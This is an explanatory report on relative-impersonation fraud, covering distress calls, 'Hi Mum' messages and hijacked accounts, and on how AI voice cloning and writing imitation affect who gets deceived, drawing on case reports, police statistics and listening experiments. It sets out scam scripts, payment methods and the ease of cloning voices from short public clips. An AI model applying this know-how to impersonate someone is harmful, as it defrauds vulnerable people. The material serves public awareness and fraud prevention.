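# Which people AI impersonation of relatives and friends will deceive, and why

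## How fraudsters pose as relatives and friends, and what AI adds

Relative impersonation fraud is the crime of obtaining money by pretending to be a relative or friend of the victim. Its best-known form is the distress call, in which a supposed child or grandchild reports an arrest, a crash or some other emergency and asks for money at once. The fraud is decades old and requires only a telephone. AI has added the voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person, and software that can write in a friend's style and hold a conversation. The quality of the imitation is only one reason why some people who receive such a call hang up within seconds and others hand over their savings.

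### A call in Florida

In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, who lives in Dover, near Tampa, answered a call and thought she heard her daughter, April Munroe, sobbing. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman with her car while texting. According to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*, a man then took over, introduced himself as Munroe's attorney and asked for $15,000 in cash for bail. He told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying this would affect her daughter's credit. She withdrew the cash, put it in a box and gave it to a driver who came to the house.

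In another call, the caller said that the unborn child had died and that the family would sue unless they got another $30,000. Brightwell's grandson was with her, as frightened as she was. In the version in WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025), he was on the phone to a family friend, who then called Brightwell with her real daughter on the line. Munroe had been at work all along. Brightwell and her husband had recently retired, and the $15,000 was their savings.

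The voice clone is the family's inference, though the headlines present it as fact. The family believe the fraudsters took Munroe's voice from videos on Facebook or another social network. FOX 13 News' *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter* notes that Hillsborough County detectives had not publicly confirmed any use of AI, and none of the three news reports cites a recording of the call. The entry *Sharon Brightwell* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, dates the call to 9 July and qualifies its mention of the clone with "purportedly". Brightwell herself has no doubt, and told WFLA, "I know my daughter's cry." Her certainty is good evidence that the impersonation worked but not of how the fraudsters did it, because an accomplice who could cry convincingly might also have deceived her.

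The reports also differ about the telephone number. WFLA and The Independent report that the call came from a number that looked like Munroe's. In the FOX 13 account, the caller said the authorities had confiscated her phone, so she was ringing from a different one. If the number did match, the fraudsters probably used caller ID spoofing, which makes a call display a number other than the caller's own. Internet telephony makes this fairly easy because the calling side supplies the number displayed. If that number is in the recipient's contacts, the phone will show the contact's name too. Spoofing involves no AI. It doesn't redirect calls made to the spoofed number, so someone who hangs up and dials the daughter's number reaches the daughter.

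This uncertainty about the voice is normal. Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, lost $5,400 in May 2026 to a man who claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) describes the use of AI only as suspected. In a Gallup survey, 12% of the scams that American adults reported for 2025 involved AI or a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person). Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, points out that this figure may be too low, since victims do not always realise that a fraudster used AI. It could also be too high, because people who have lost a large sum to a stranger's acting may well prefer to think that AI was involved, and AI imitation was widely known by 2025.

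### The fraud before voice clones

Fraudsters have been asking for money to free prisoners for at least two centuries. In the Spanish Prisoner swindle, which the French detective Eugène François Vidocq described in his memoirs, a stranger asked for help in freeing a rich man held in Spain, who in some versions was a distant relation of the victim. The swindle relied mostly on greed, since the victim expected a reward, whereas modern telephone versions rely on the affection and fear of victims who want only a child's safety in return.

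North Americans know the telephone version as the grandparent scam. By April 2012 it was common enough for the FBI to publish a warning, which Montgomery County, Maryland, cites on its page *Family member kidnapped or in distress scam*. In Japan the same fraud spread in the early 2000s as *ore ore sagi*, or "it's me" fraud, in which the caller opens with only "it's me" and a worried parent supplies a son's name. The German *Enkeltrick*, or "grandchild trick", goes back to the 1990s and often starts with the caller inviting the victim to guess who is calling. Once the victim has guessed, the "grandchild" asks for cash for an urgent purchase and sends a friend to collect it. German police also know a harsher form, the shock call, in which a weeping relative has supposedly killed someone on the road and a false police officer demands bail. Brightwell received nearly the same call, but the shock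 call was already circulating in Germany before cloning tools were cheap.

In all of these cases the victim helps the impersonator, by offering a name or by hearing a loved one in a stranger's sobs. Callers encourage this. Emily Wu, an attorney at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, describes callers who pose as grandchildren and speak softly or make an excuse for sounding different. They beg for secrecy, perhaps citing a "gag order", and may pass the call to a fake lawyer. Someone then comes to the door for the cash. This scam script, meaning the ordered steps from first contact to collecting the money, doesn't require a copied voice at any point.

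Even the pregnant woman in Brightwell's call was a stock detail. In a typical example given by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, the grandchild has supposedly injured a pregnant woman or a diplomat. The fraudsters may have tailored the voice to Brightwell, but they used a standard story.

The FTC's November 2026 alert on grandchild scams shows that the basic scam has changed little. According to CyberSec24's summary, *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), the caller poses as a grandchild or another loved one who needs money immediately for something such as bail or car repairs. Scammers often demand secrecy, and they want payment by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card, all of which are hard to reverse. Some gather information from social media, including where family members live. The FTC's newer warning is that some also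 imitate the relative's voice or fake a video, so recognising a voice or face no longer proves who is calling. The agency presents cloning as an addition that some callers make to a fraud that works without it.

### Four stages between the call and the loss

The fraud succeeds only if the fraudster reaches the victim and the victim accepts that the caller is the relative, accepts the story, and pays. People drop out at each of these four stages, for different reasons.

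Someone who never answers unknown numbers is hard to reach. Someone whose only grandson is four years old will not believe that an adult caller is him. A question can also expose the caller, and the FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* suggests asking something only the real person would know, such as where they spent last Thanksgiving. A mother may believe that she is talking to her son but not that he crashed a car, because he does not drive. A person who believes the whole story may still not pay, because they have no money to send, a bank clerk's question exposes the scam, or they mention the emergency to somebody else first.

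A man named Schildhorn escaped in that last way, and told his story to the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging in November 2023. He believed the voice and thought his son Brett had been in an accident. According to AARP, the American association for older people, he rang his daughter-in-law and asked her to alert Brett's office. Soon Brett was on a video call, telling his father that it was a scam. Brightwell went through all four stages on the first demand. On the second, a family friend's call stopped her, although she had become no better at judging the voice.

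The stages need not come in order. Del Mastro first heard the kidnapping story from a stranger, then heard the voice as proof. The stages also reinforce each other, because a terrible story leaves the listener less able to examine the voice, and a familiar voice makes the story harder to doubt. Distinguishing them still matters because the measurements people quote about this fraud refer to different stages. Exposure means receiving a fraudulent call or message, whether or not one believes it. Susceptibility is the chance that an exposed person will believe and comply. Loss depends on both, and on how much money the person has and whether a bank stops the payment.

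AI can increase the number of victims by making people easier to fool or by helping fraudsters reach more people. Suppose fraudsters reach 1,000 people, 300 accept the caller as a relative, 150 of those believe the story, and 60 of those pay. Susceptibility is then 6%. If voice clones doubled the number who accept the caller, and the same proportions then believed the story and paid, 120 people would pay. If the fraudsters instead kept their old voices and used software to reach 10,000 people, 600 would pay, although no one had become easier to fool. Loss figures alone are not enough to distinguish these two changes. According to DFN's *AI Voice Cloning*, the FBI's total for AI-assisted distress scams in 2025 was a little over $5 million. That understates the true loss because it leaves out victims who never complained or never suspected AI.

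### What AI supplies

A cloned voice mainly affects whether the victim believes the caller is who they claim to be. A cloning program starts with a general model of human speech, trained on recordings of many speakers. From a short sample of one person, it estimates what is particular to that voice, such as pitch, timbre and accent, and can then speak new sentences in it. The FTC warned in 2023 that a short clip from content posted online was enough. McAfee, which sells security software, got what it called an 85% match from three seconds of speech. That figure measures how similar the two voices are, not the share of people who would be deceived.

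Voice-cloning tools are fairly easy to access. In March 2025 the American testing organisation Consumer Reports assessed six popular products, and four let its researchers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio. Arshad reports that the only safeguard at those four companies was a box that users ticked to claim the legal right to the voice. With a clone, a fraudster no longer needs to speak softly or blame a cold for sounding different, and may deceive people who would have noticed the wrong voice. A clone helps much less with people who were already supplying the relative's or friend's name themselves.

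In text messages, fraudsters can imitate a person's writing instead of their voice. A language model that has seen some of a person's messages can copy their spelling, greetings and jokes. It can also produce many fluent messages, so it affects both how many people a fraudster reaches and how many of them believe the sender is who they claim to be. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, lists cloned voices, faked video and the ability to send convincing messages to more people among the things AI gives scammers.

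Personal details help at three of the four stages. They tell a fraudster whom to contact and which relative to imitate, and they let the story mention a real town or job. Fraudsters had these details long before AI. The FTC's standing page says that they find them on social media or by breaking into a relative's email, "and sometimes they simply guess." AI can reduce the labour. A person might take an afternoon to read through one family's public posts, while software can do it in moments for a long list of families. Whether fraudsters use software this way is less clear, because published accounts of individual cases rarely establish how the caller got the details. Brightwell, for example, only suspects that someone researched her family online.

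Automated conversation affects the first stage most, since a program can hold many calls at once. It could also help with the story, by answering a doubtful grandparent's questions without hesitation, and with payment, by staying on the line until the victim has sent the money. One criminal spent five hours, most of a working day, directing Del Mastro as she wired $5,400 from several places. AI has changed the collection of money least, and Brightwell's fraudsters still had to send a driver for the box.

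### Recorded clip, live conversion and automated caller

A "cloned voice on the phone" can mean three things, which differ most in what happens when the victim asks a question.

In the simplest case, the fraudster plays a prerecorded clip over the phone. The clip can't respond to anything the victim says. The call to Del Mastro seems to fit this pattern. She heard a few panicked phrases in her daughter's voice, then "they just cut it off", and the man ordered her not to speak. A clip works well in a script where the relative cries for a few seconds before a lawyer or kidnapper takes the phone, because the victim has no chance to talk to the relative. But fraudsters used this handover long before voice cloning, to limit scrutiny of an impostor, so it is weak evidence that a voice was cloned.

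With live voice conversion, a fraudster speaks and software changes the sound into the relative's voice almost at once. The fraudster still supplies the words and timing. Someone posing as a daughter can therefore respond to her mother's questions, but will get stuck on any they don't know the answer to, such as the name of the family dog. Each fraudster can hold only one such conversation at a time.

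In a fully automated call, one program turns the victim's words into text, a language model composes a reply, and a cloning program says it aloud in the relative's voice. Businesses already answer customers this way, using ordinary synthetic voices. Nothing in the accounts of Brightwell's and Del Mastro's calls suggests automation, and in both calls a man did most of the persuading. If software took over his part, the number of distress calls would no longer depend on how many criminals were available to make them, and far more people could receive such calls, even if they were no easier to deceive than before.

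## Whether people can tell a cloned voice from a relative's

Someone who answers the phone can judge whether the voice is human and whether it belongs to a person they know. A clone may sound perfectly human but not much like the listener's daughter, or it may sound like her but slightly mechanical. In the older grandparent scam, a human accomplice sobbed down the line, so the ability to spot AI would have protected nobody. Most listening experiments measure that ability. Far fewer test whether listeners can identify the speaker, which is what a frightened parent is trying to do.

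### Recognising a person and recognising AI

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both judgements on the same set of voices. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recordings of each person.

One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words in each and decided whether the same person had spoken both. The researchers did not mention AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83.3% of the time. That figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11.1% for real clips of two people whom the researchers had paired for their similar voices, so the listeners were not just answering "same" every time. A second group, of 300, heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or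 AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The 11.1% is roughly how often a human impostor with a similar voice could succeed on sound alone, while the clone succeeded more than 80% of the time. But these listeners had never heard either speaker before and had only a few seconds of the voice for comparison.

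*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a lower figure. Its 1,290 listeners heard the voices of 100 American public figures, whom they mostly failed to recognise, and accepted a clone as the same speaker in only 59% of responses. But they also accepted two genuine recordings of the same person, taken from different interviews and podcasts, only 69% of the time, and recordings of two different people of similar background 26% of the time. People sound different from one day to the next, and listeners who don't know them often mistake one speaker for two. Compared with genuine recordings, clones received about a sixth fewer "same" answers in the earlier experiment and about a seventh fewer in this one, though the comparison is rough because one figure is a median across listeners and the other pools all responses. The remaining flaws in a clone still seem small compared with the ordinary variation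 in a person's voice.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners were even worse at telling real speech from cloned speech than Barrington's team had found. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 clones of them. They judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that chance could explain. A separate group of 50 heard the same real recordings mixed with generic AI voices, which ElevenLabs had generated to fit an age, sex and accent. These listeners judged only 41% of the AI voices to be human. People who feel confident because they can recognise the synthetic narrator of an online video are therefore relying on experience with voices that are easier to detect than clones.

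Lavan's team removed background noise, breaths and hesitations from all the clips. This took away some of the cues that make real speech sound human, so their test was probably harder than listening to raw recordings. But they collected their data in October 2024, and cloning is at least as good now, so current clones may be harder to detect than the ones they tested.

### What a judgement of "fake" is worth

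The largest of these experiments is an online game run by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) analyses 35,532 judgements by 1,768 players, who heard one clip at a time and called it real or fake. The fakes came from 138 speech systems, compared with 13 in a 2021 version of the game. Between the two versions, accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but trust real speech less.

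The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. A player who calls every clip fake will catch every fake without hearing anything. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one of the answers. It uses two proportions: the hit rate H, here the share of fakes that listeners call fake, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of real clips that they call fake. The measure of ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

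d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that a person can't tell the difference. Someone who leans towards neither answer is right about 69% of the time with a d′ of 1, and about 84% of the time with a d′ of 2.

In 2021 H was 72.9% and F was 27.3%, which gives 0.61 − (−0.60), or about 1.2. In 2026 H was 71.2% and F was 35.9%, which gives 0.56 − (−0.36), or about 0.9. If players had kept their 2021 ability and only become more suspicious, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes instead of 71%. Players got worse at telling the two apart, but the share of fakes they caught fell only slightly because they had also become more suspicious.

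The same figures show how much a listener should change their mind when a voice sounds odd. In 2026 players called 71.2% of fake clips and 35.9% of real clips fake, so a judgement of "fake" about doubles the odds that a clip is fake. Suppose a grandfather, going by the story alone, thinks there is a 25% chance that the caller is a fraudster, which is odds of 1 to 3. If the voice then sounds fake to him, the odds rise to about 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. If it sounds real, the odds fall by a little over half and the probability drops to 13%, which is still too high a risk to justify handing over $15,000.

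The table below shows the results of this calculation for the experiments described so far. The d′ in the Lavan row is the researchers' reported value, and the rest are calculated from average accuracy.

| Experiment | Fakes judged fake | Real clips judged fake | d′ | A "fake" judgement multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer game, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
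| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 61.3% | 35.9% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 38% | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The Fraunhofer rows are the roughest. The game more often plays clips from systems that have fooled people, so the 71.2% figure comes from a deliberately difficult mix and would change with a different one. The row for commercial systems is a better guide to fraud because these are the easiest for a criminal to use. Players chose to take part, could replay a clip as often as they liked and learned the right answer after each round, and none of them heard a voice they knew. Even so, the rows for commercial clones all suggest that the sound of a voice is at best modest evidence of whether it is real. A meta-analysis of 56 studies by Diel and colleagues, which Müller and Choong cite, likewise found an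 average accuracy of 62% on audio.

The Fraunhofer paper's title overstates how certain it is that people in general have become more distrustful of real speech. In Lavan and colleagues' first two experiments, listeners accepted 81% of the real recordings as human when the other clips were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when the other clips were clones. Both experiments ran on the same day, so a change in society can't explain the 19-point difference. The fakes in the Fraunhofer game also improved between 2021 and 2026, and two of the three collections that supplied its real clips did not exist in 2021. Either of these could account for a drop of 8.6 points. If the distrust does extend to everyday calls, it will save some people from fraud but also lead some parents to hang up on a child who is in real trouble.

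*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 22 people heard 16 clips of actual fraud scripts for bank, tax, lottery and prize calls. Half the clips used AI voices. Average accuracy was 37.5%, worse than guessing. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's d′ of roughly zero, because people with no ability to tell the voices apart should score about 50%. A score of 37.5% means that they could tell the voices apart to some extent but chose the wrong label. The experiment used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so one unusual speaker could have produced this result. The AI voices were generic, so the experiment did not test impersonation. Its most useful finding is that people were often moderately or highly confident in their wrong answers.

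### Whether knowing the speaker helps

In natural speech, people recognise the voice of someone close to them much more accurately than a voice they have just learned. Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan, in *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, recorded 16 couples who had been together for at least six months, and typically for years, and tested whether each person could pick out their partner's voice from two others of the same sex. Participants recognised their partner from a single "um" or "mm", lasting about half a second, 91.3% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a voice they had just learned in the laboratory. With a full sentence, recognition of the partner rose to 98.9%.

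The researchers then altered the sentences by shifting pitch and the apparent length of the speaker's vocal tract, which makes a voice sound more masculine or more feminine. After the strongest changes, people still recognised their partner 62.2% of the time. Most of their mistakes were rejecting the altered partner as somebody else, and they almost never accepted somebody else as the partner. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, found a likely basis for this precision when they scanned the brains of 26 people listening to a friend or partner. Different clips of the familiar voice produced more distinct patterns of activity than different clips of a newly learned voice, so listeners seem to carry a more detailed picture of how the familiar person can sound. In *Sorting Through the Impact of Familiarity when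 Processing Vocal Identity*, people who knew the speakers were better both at grouping one person's clips and at keeping similar voices apart.

None of these experiments included a clone, and their results support opposite predictions about whether knowing a voice helps a listener detect one. A listener who remembers a voice in detail should notice small errors that a stranger would miss. But someone who can recognise a partner from half a second of "um" needs very little to be convinced, and a clone that reproduces the right features may trigger recognition before any error is audible. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the quality of the clone.

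*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (Rosi et al., 2025) comes closest to testing this. Rosi's team recorded pairs of people who knew each other, cloned their voices, and had 47 of these participants rate clips of themselves and their friend for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people, who knew none of the speakers, rated the same voices. Strangers tended to rate the clones above the real recordings, while friends rated them about the same or lower on every trait except dominance. Listeners gave higher ratings to clones that sounded to them more like the real speaker. Friends evidently heard something that strangers did not. Rosi's team suggest that cloning software may shift accents and speaking styles towards a common norm, which strangers like. If so, a relative with a strong regional accent could be harder to copy convincingly.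 *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of voices as evidence, cites experiments with clones in which a difference in accent alone affected whether listeners heard one speaker or two.

These ratings don't measure how often people detect a clone. A daughter with a heavy cold may sound less attractive and less competent than usual, but her mother still knows who she is. If friends gave a clone an average of 55 out of 100 for trustworthiness and the real voice 60, a few of them may have realized the clone was fake, or all of them may have found it slightly flat without doubting it. The average can't show which of these happened, and a fraud would be stopped only in the first case.

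The one detection figure for a known voice comes from Barnekow and colleagues, who cloned a university professor's voice and played the clone to people familiar with the professor. According to the review of earlier work in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), they recognised it as a clone in only 37% of cases. Participants chose among five answers, from "real" to "fake" with "no idea" as one of them, so this figure can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The review gives no figure for people who had never heard the professor, so we can't tell whether familiarity helped or hurt. Knowing a lecturer is also very different from knowing one's own child. Still, the result shows that people don't automatically notice when software is imitating someone they have often heard.

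A fair guess is that relatives detect a cloned voice more often than the strangers tested in most experiments, especially if the clone is poor or they have time to listen, but that a good clone still fools many of them. There is too little evidence to estimate how often.

### From the laboratory to the telephone

Couples in the first Kanber experiment almost never mistook another natural voice for their partner's, yet human fraudsters have been passing themselves off as grandchildren for decades. They succeed partly because they can call many households and need to fool only a few. The rest of their success must come from the conditions of the call, which differ from those of the experiments, where listeners were calm and heard clear speech.

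Crying is probably the most important difference, since none of these experimenters played listeners the sobs of someone they loved. Kanber and colleagues describe the two closest earlier experiments. Zarate and colleagues briefly taught listeners five voices, then tested them on sounds such as laughs, coughs, cries and grunts. The listeners did better than chance but worse than with speech. Lavan, Scott and McGettigan asked students to compare vowels and laughter from their own lecturers. The students did better than people who did not know the lecturers, but their accuracy was still low. Partners hear each other say "um" every day, but few parents have often heard an adult child sob in terror, so they have little to compare it with. This helps a human actor as much as it helps a clone.

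An ordinary phone call cuts off the higher frequencies, which removes some of the traces of synthesis and some of what makes a voice distinctive. Listeners can also blame the line for anything that still sounds odd. Participants in the experiments by Barrington and colleagues mentioned background noise as a clue 79 times, but the amount of noise in a clip had no significant effect on how well they did, and the researchers advise people to disregard it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection (2026)* lists audio quality and listeners' preconceptions among the factors that change results from one experiment to another. These studies did not measure how much a phone line reduces people's ability to recognize a clone of a relative's voice.

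Clips in the Barrington experiments lasted about five seconds on average, similar to the few phrases a fake "daughter" says before a fake "lawyer" takes the phone. Listeners were better at spotting AI in longer clips and in unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 76.7% for unscripted clips and 56.7% for sentences read aloud, but the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the two effects are hard to separate. The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. This seems reasonable, but no participant conversed with a clone, and in live voice conversion a human fraudster supplies natural pauses and hesitations. Also, in the identity test, listeners answered "same" more often for longer clips, with real and cloned pairs taken together. Listening longer might therefore help someone who suspects AI but reassure someone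 who is only wondering whether the caller is really their daughter.

Expectation matters more than any of this. In the detection tests people knew that they were listening for fakes, and in the Fraunhofer and Barrington tests about half the clips were fake. Among calls at home the proportion is tiny. If one in a thousand calls in a daughter's voice came from a fraudster, a voice that "sounds fake" would raise the chance of fraud only to about one in five hundred, and a cold would be a more likely explanation. People are therefore right to ignore slight oddness on an ordinary day. A plea for secret cash should make them far more suspicious, but it arrives together with the shock. By then they may have seen the daughter's name on the screen, or decided for themselves who is sobbing. Barrington's identity test, in which nobody had mentioned AI and listeners accepted most clones, resembles this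 situation more closely than the detection tests do.

How shock affects listening is largely guesswork. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge real and cloned newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task, in which they compared each item in a sequence with the one before. This light mental load did not generally reduce accuracy. In a second experiment, people who watched related news footage while listening did better. These results don't support the idea that any distraction makes people easier to fool. But doing a memory task is very different from believing that one's child is in jail. Fear may also work in another way, because a mother who hears something wrong with the voice can attribute it to the accident the caller describes.

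### Expertise, hearing and age

Knowing about computers helps very little. In the Fraunhofer game, players who gave themselves the top score for IT skill were about four percentage points more accurate than everyone else, and the other four levels did not differ. Gohsen's review cites three earlier studies in which a background in computing made no difference. Native English speakers had no significant advantage in the 2026 game either, though they had one in 2021. Practice in the game raised accuracy by about four points before levelling off. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but not their accuracy.

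Hard-of-hearing people may spot fake voices about as well as hearing people when they can also see the speaker. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, tested 80 people in person with short videos, some of which had a fake voice and an untouched picture. The 15 hard-of-hearing participants, with mild to severe loss, caught 90.0% of the fake voices, against 90.3% for hearing people. Users of cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically, caught 79.4%. Deaf participants without implants caught 41.2%, and they were about as likely to call a real clip fake. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants as a whole wrongly rejected 29.7% of the real clips, compared with 11.2% for hearing people, so their errors leaned towards suspicion, which works against a fraudster. These detection rates would probably be lower on the telephone, where there is no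 face to compare with the voice. The groups were also small, and the researchers recruited partly on campuses, so the result for hard-of-hearing people may not apply to someone who is losing their hearing at 80.

The experiments provide the least evidence about age. Barrington and colleagues found no effect in listeners aged 18 to 77, and Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend in 2026, although accuracy had declined with age in the 2021 game. The finding that age makes no difference comes almost entirely from people too young to have an adult grandchild. Barrington's listeners had an average age of 35, the Fraunhofer analysis by age covers only players from 18 to 49, and the couples who recognised each other so well were all 40 or younger. Of the 1,258 listeners who filled in the questionnaire for Tang and Groh, six said that they were 65 or over.

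## Messages written in a relative's or friend's name

A fraudster who writes instead of phoning doesn't need to imitate a voice. In one form of written impersonation, called the "Hi Mum" scam in Australia and Britain, the fraudster messages from an unknown number and claims to be the recipient's child using a new or borrowed phone. In the other form, account takeover, the fraudster gains control of someone's WhatsApp, Facebook or email account and writes to their contacts.

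A fraudster who sends a "Hi Mum" message has to explain why it comes from an unfamiliar number. One who takes over a friend's account writes under the friend's real name and photograph, and can ask for money in a chat that the friend and the recipient have used for years. The fraudster then only has to explain why the friend suddenly needs money.

### "Hi Mum" in Australia and Britain

In 2022 the parents of Vanessa Forster, of Wickham in Western Australia, received a message in her name saying that she had dropped her phone in the toilet and was going to use her friend Jodie's. About ten seconds later another message came, supposedly from Jodie's phone. The excuse explained the new number, and Forster's mother stopped writing to her daughter's real one because she thought that phone was broken (Ngaarda Media, *MUM SCAMMED $15 000 FROM DECEPTIVE TEXTS*, 2022).

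Most of these messages arrive through WhatsApp, according to the ACCC (2022), Australia's consumer regulator. Some senders know the child's name. Others write only "it's me" and, like the Japanese callers of the early 2000s, leave the parent to supply the name. After some friendly chat, the "child" asks for money for an urgent bill or a replacement phone, and claims to be unable to get into online banking to explain why the parent must pay an unfamiliar account.

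The ACCC counted more than 1,150 victims and A$2.6 million in losses in the first seven months of 2022, or about A$2,300 each. By late that year, losses had reached A$7.2 million across at least 11,100 victims, according to The Independent's *Australians have lost over $7m to ‘hi mum’ text message scam* (2022). That is only about A$650 each, so the later victim count probably includes people who reported a message without losing money.

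The fraud outlasted that wave. Consumer Protection WA's *Hi Mum, bye money* records that 25 people in Western Australia lost almost A$120,000 in two months of 2024, an average of about A$4,800 each, with a largest single loss of A$19,810. IDCARE's *'Hi Mum' scam continues to trick parents three years on* (2025) reports that calls about the scam rose 37.5% in 2024. IDCARE, a charity that supports victims, suggests that people may be forgetting the warnings of 2022, but a rise in the number of messages would also have led to more calls. Australian reports of scams by text message fell by 73.5% between 2023 and 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). That figure covers every kind of text-message scam, and a fraud that runs mostly on WhatsApp may not have followed the trend.

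People over 55 made 82% of the reports to the ACCC in 2022 and bore 95% of the losses, so their average loss per report was about four times that of younger people. These differences could arise even if older people were no more gullible. A message that opens with "Hi Mum" can hardly deceive a woman of 25, because she has no grown child who might have sent it. Older parents may also have more money to send.

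The figures for women also need careful interpretation. The ACCC warned that the fraudsters were targeting women, and women over 55 made more than two-thirds of the reports. But they lost a little over A$1.4 million, not much more than half the total. If all these figures cover the same reports, men over 55 made at most about 15% of the reports and lost around 40% of the money. These men may have sent larger sums, or they may have reported the fraud only when they had lost money.

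British figures are less complete. Virgin Money's *Protect against WhatsApp scammers* (2026) cites a survey in which 35% of consumers had received a "Hi Mum" or "Hi Dad" message. Yet victims reported only £226,744 in losses to Action Fraud, the national reporting service, between 2023 and 2025, according to The Independent's *WhatsApp scam known as ‘hi mum’ evolving at ‘breakneck speed’, expert warns*. The 25 victims in Western Australia, a state of about three million people, lost roughly a quarter of that amount in two months. The reported British total is therefore almost certainly a small fraction of the real losses.

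Among customers of Santander UK, fraudsters who posed as sons were the most successful, followed by those who posed as daughters and then mothers. This ranking isn't enough to conclude that parents are more willing to help sons, because it doesn't show how many messages of each kind the fraudsters sent. A message that begins "Hi Mum" could also be from either a son or a daughter until the mother replies with a name.

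### Fake friends and stolen accounts in Singapore

Singapore's police publish the most detailed figures. The police count "fake friend call" scams separately from "social media impersonation", in which someone poses as a friend, relative or colleague on a social network or messaging app. The "fake friend call" category is named for calls, so it is not a count of written messages, but it is a useful comparison. The table draws on the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* and *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*.

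| Period | Fake friend call cases | Average loss per fake friend case | Social media impersonation cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,859 | S$3,370 | 1,570 |
| 2024 | 4,179 | S$3,263 | 728 |
| First half of 2025 | 1,052 | S$2,850 | 397 |
| First half of 2026 | 353 | S$2,319 | 587 |

Singapore's police attribute the 2024 fall in fake friend cases to the break-up of three syndicates in Johor Bahru, just across the Malaysian border, and the arrest of 19 people. If they are right, cases fell because fewer criminals were attempting the scam, rather than because Singaporeans had become harder to fool.

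Social media impersonation has recently moved in the opposite direction. In the first half of 2026, 391 of the 587 cases involved hijacked WhatsApp accounts, more than the total number of fake friend call cases. The fraudsters asked the account owner's contacts for an emergency loan or claimed to have trouble with a bank transfer, and sometimes asked for more money after the first payment. Victims typically discovered the fraud only when they checked with the real owner. The average loss across the category was S$6,698, or about S$3,100 without a single case of about S$2.1 million. The lower figure is close to the usual loss in a fake friend call.

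One possible reason for the divergence is that by the end of 2025 more than 1.1 million phone subscribers had blocked calls from abroad, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. Such a block can stop a stranger phoning from Malaysia, but not a message from a friend's own account.

Both frauds deceive many people in their fifties and early sixties. The 2024 figures imply that about 55% of fake friend victims were 50 or older, assuming one victim per case, compared with 29% of all scam victims. Most of these older victims were between 50 and 64. That age group was also the largest among victims of social media impersonation in early 2026, at 35.5%.

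### What the reader can check, and what a model can copy

Someone reading a message can judge whether it is genuine by the number, the account, the writing style and the memories it mentions. A language model can't supply the right number or account. A "Hi Mum" fraudster writes from an unfamiliar number and explains it by claiming to have broken their phone, while other fraudsters take over the relative's or friend's real account. A language model can help the fraudster imitate the person's style and mention shared memories, but how well depends on what material the fraudster has.

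The usual "Hi Mum" fraudster has no examples of the real daughter's writing, and gets around this by writing very little. A dozen words about a broken phone give a parent little chance to notice that the daughter's habits are missing. A model could only imitate those habits if it had examples of her writing, and public posts are a poor guide because few people write to their mother as they write on Instagram.

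Private messages are a much better guide because they show how the sender writes to this recipient and contain memories the two share. A fraudster who takes over an account may be able to read them, depending on the service and how they got in. The ACCC, like the FTC, suggests asking a personal question. This works well against a stranger with a list of phone numbers, but less well against someone who can search ten years of messages for the name of a hotel where the two once stayed. A better question is about something the two people have never written down.

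A model can imitate a friend best after a fraudster has taken over the friend's account. Imitation is least necessary then, because the recipient already trusts the account. It helps mainly if the recipient grows suspicious and starts asking questions.

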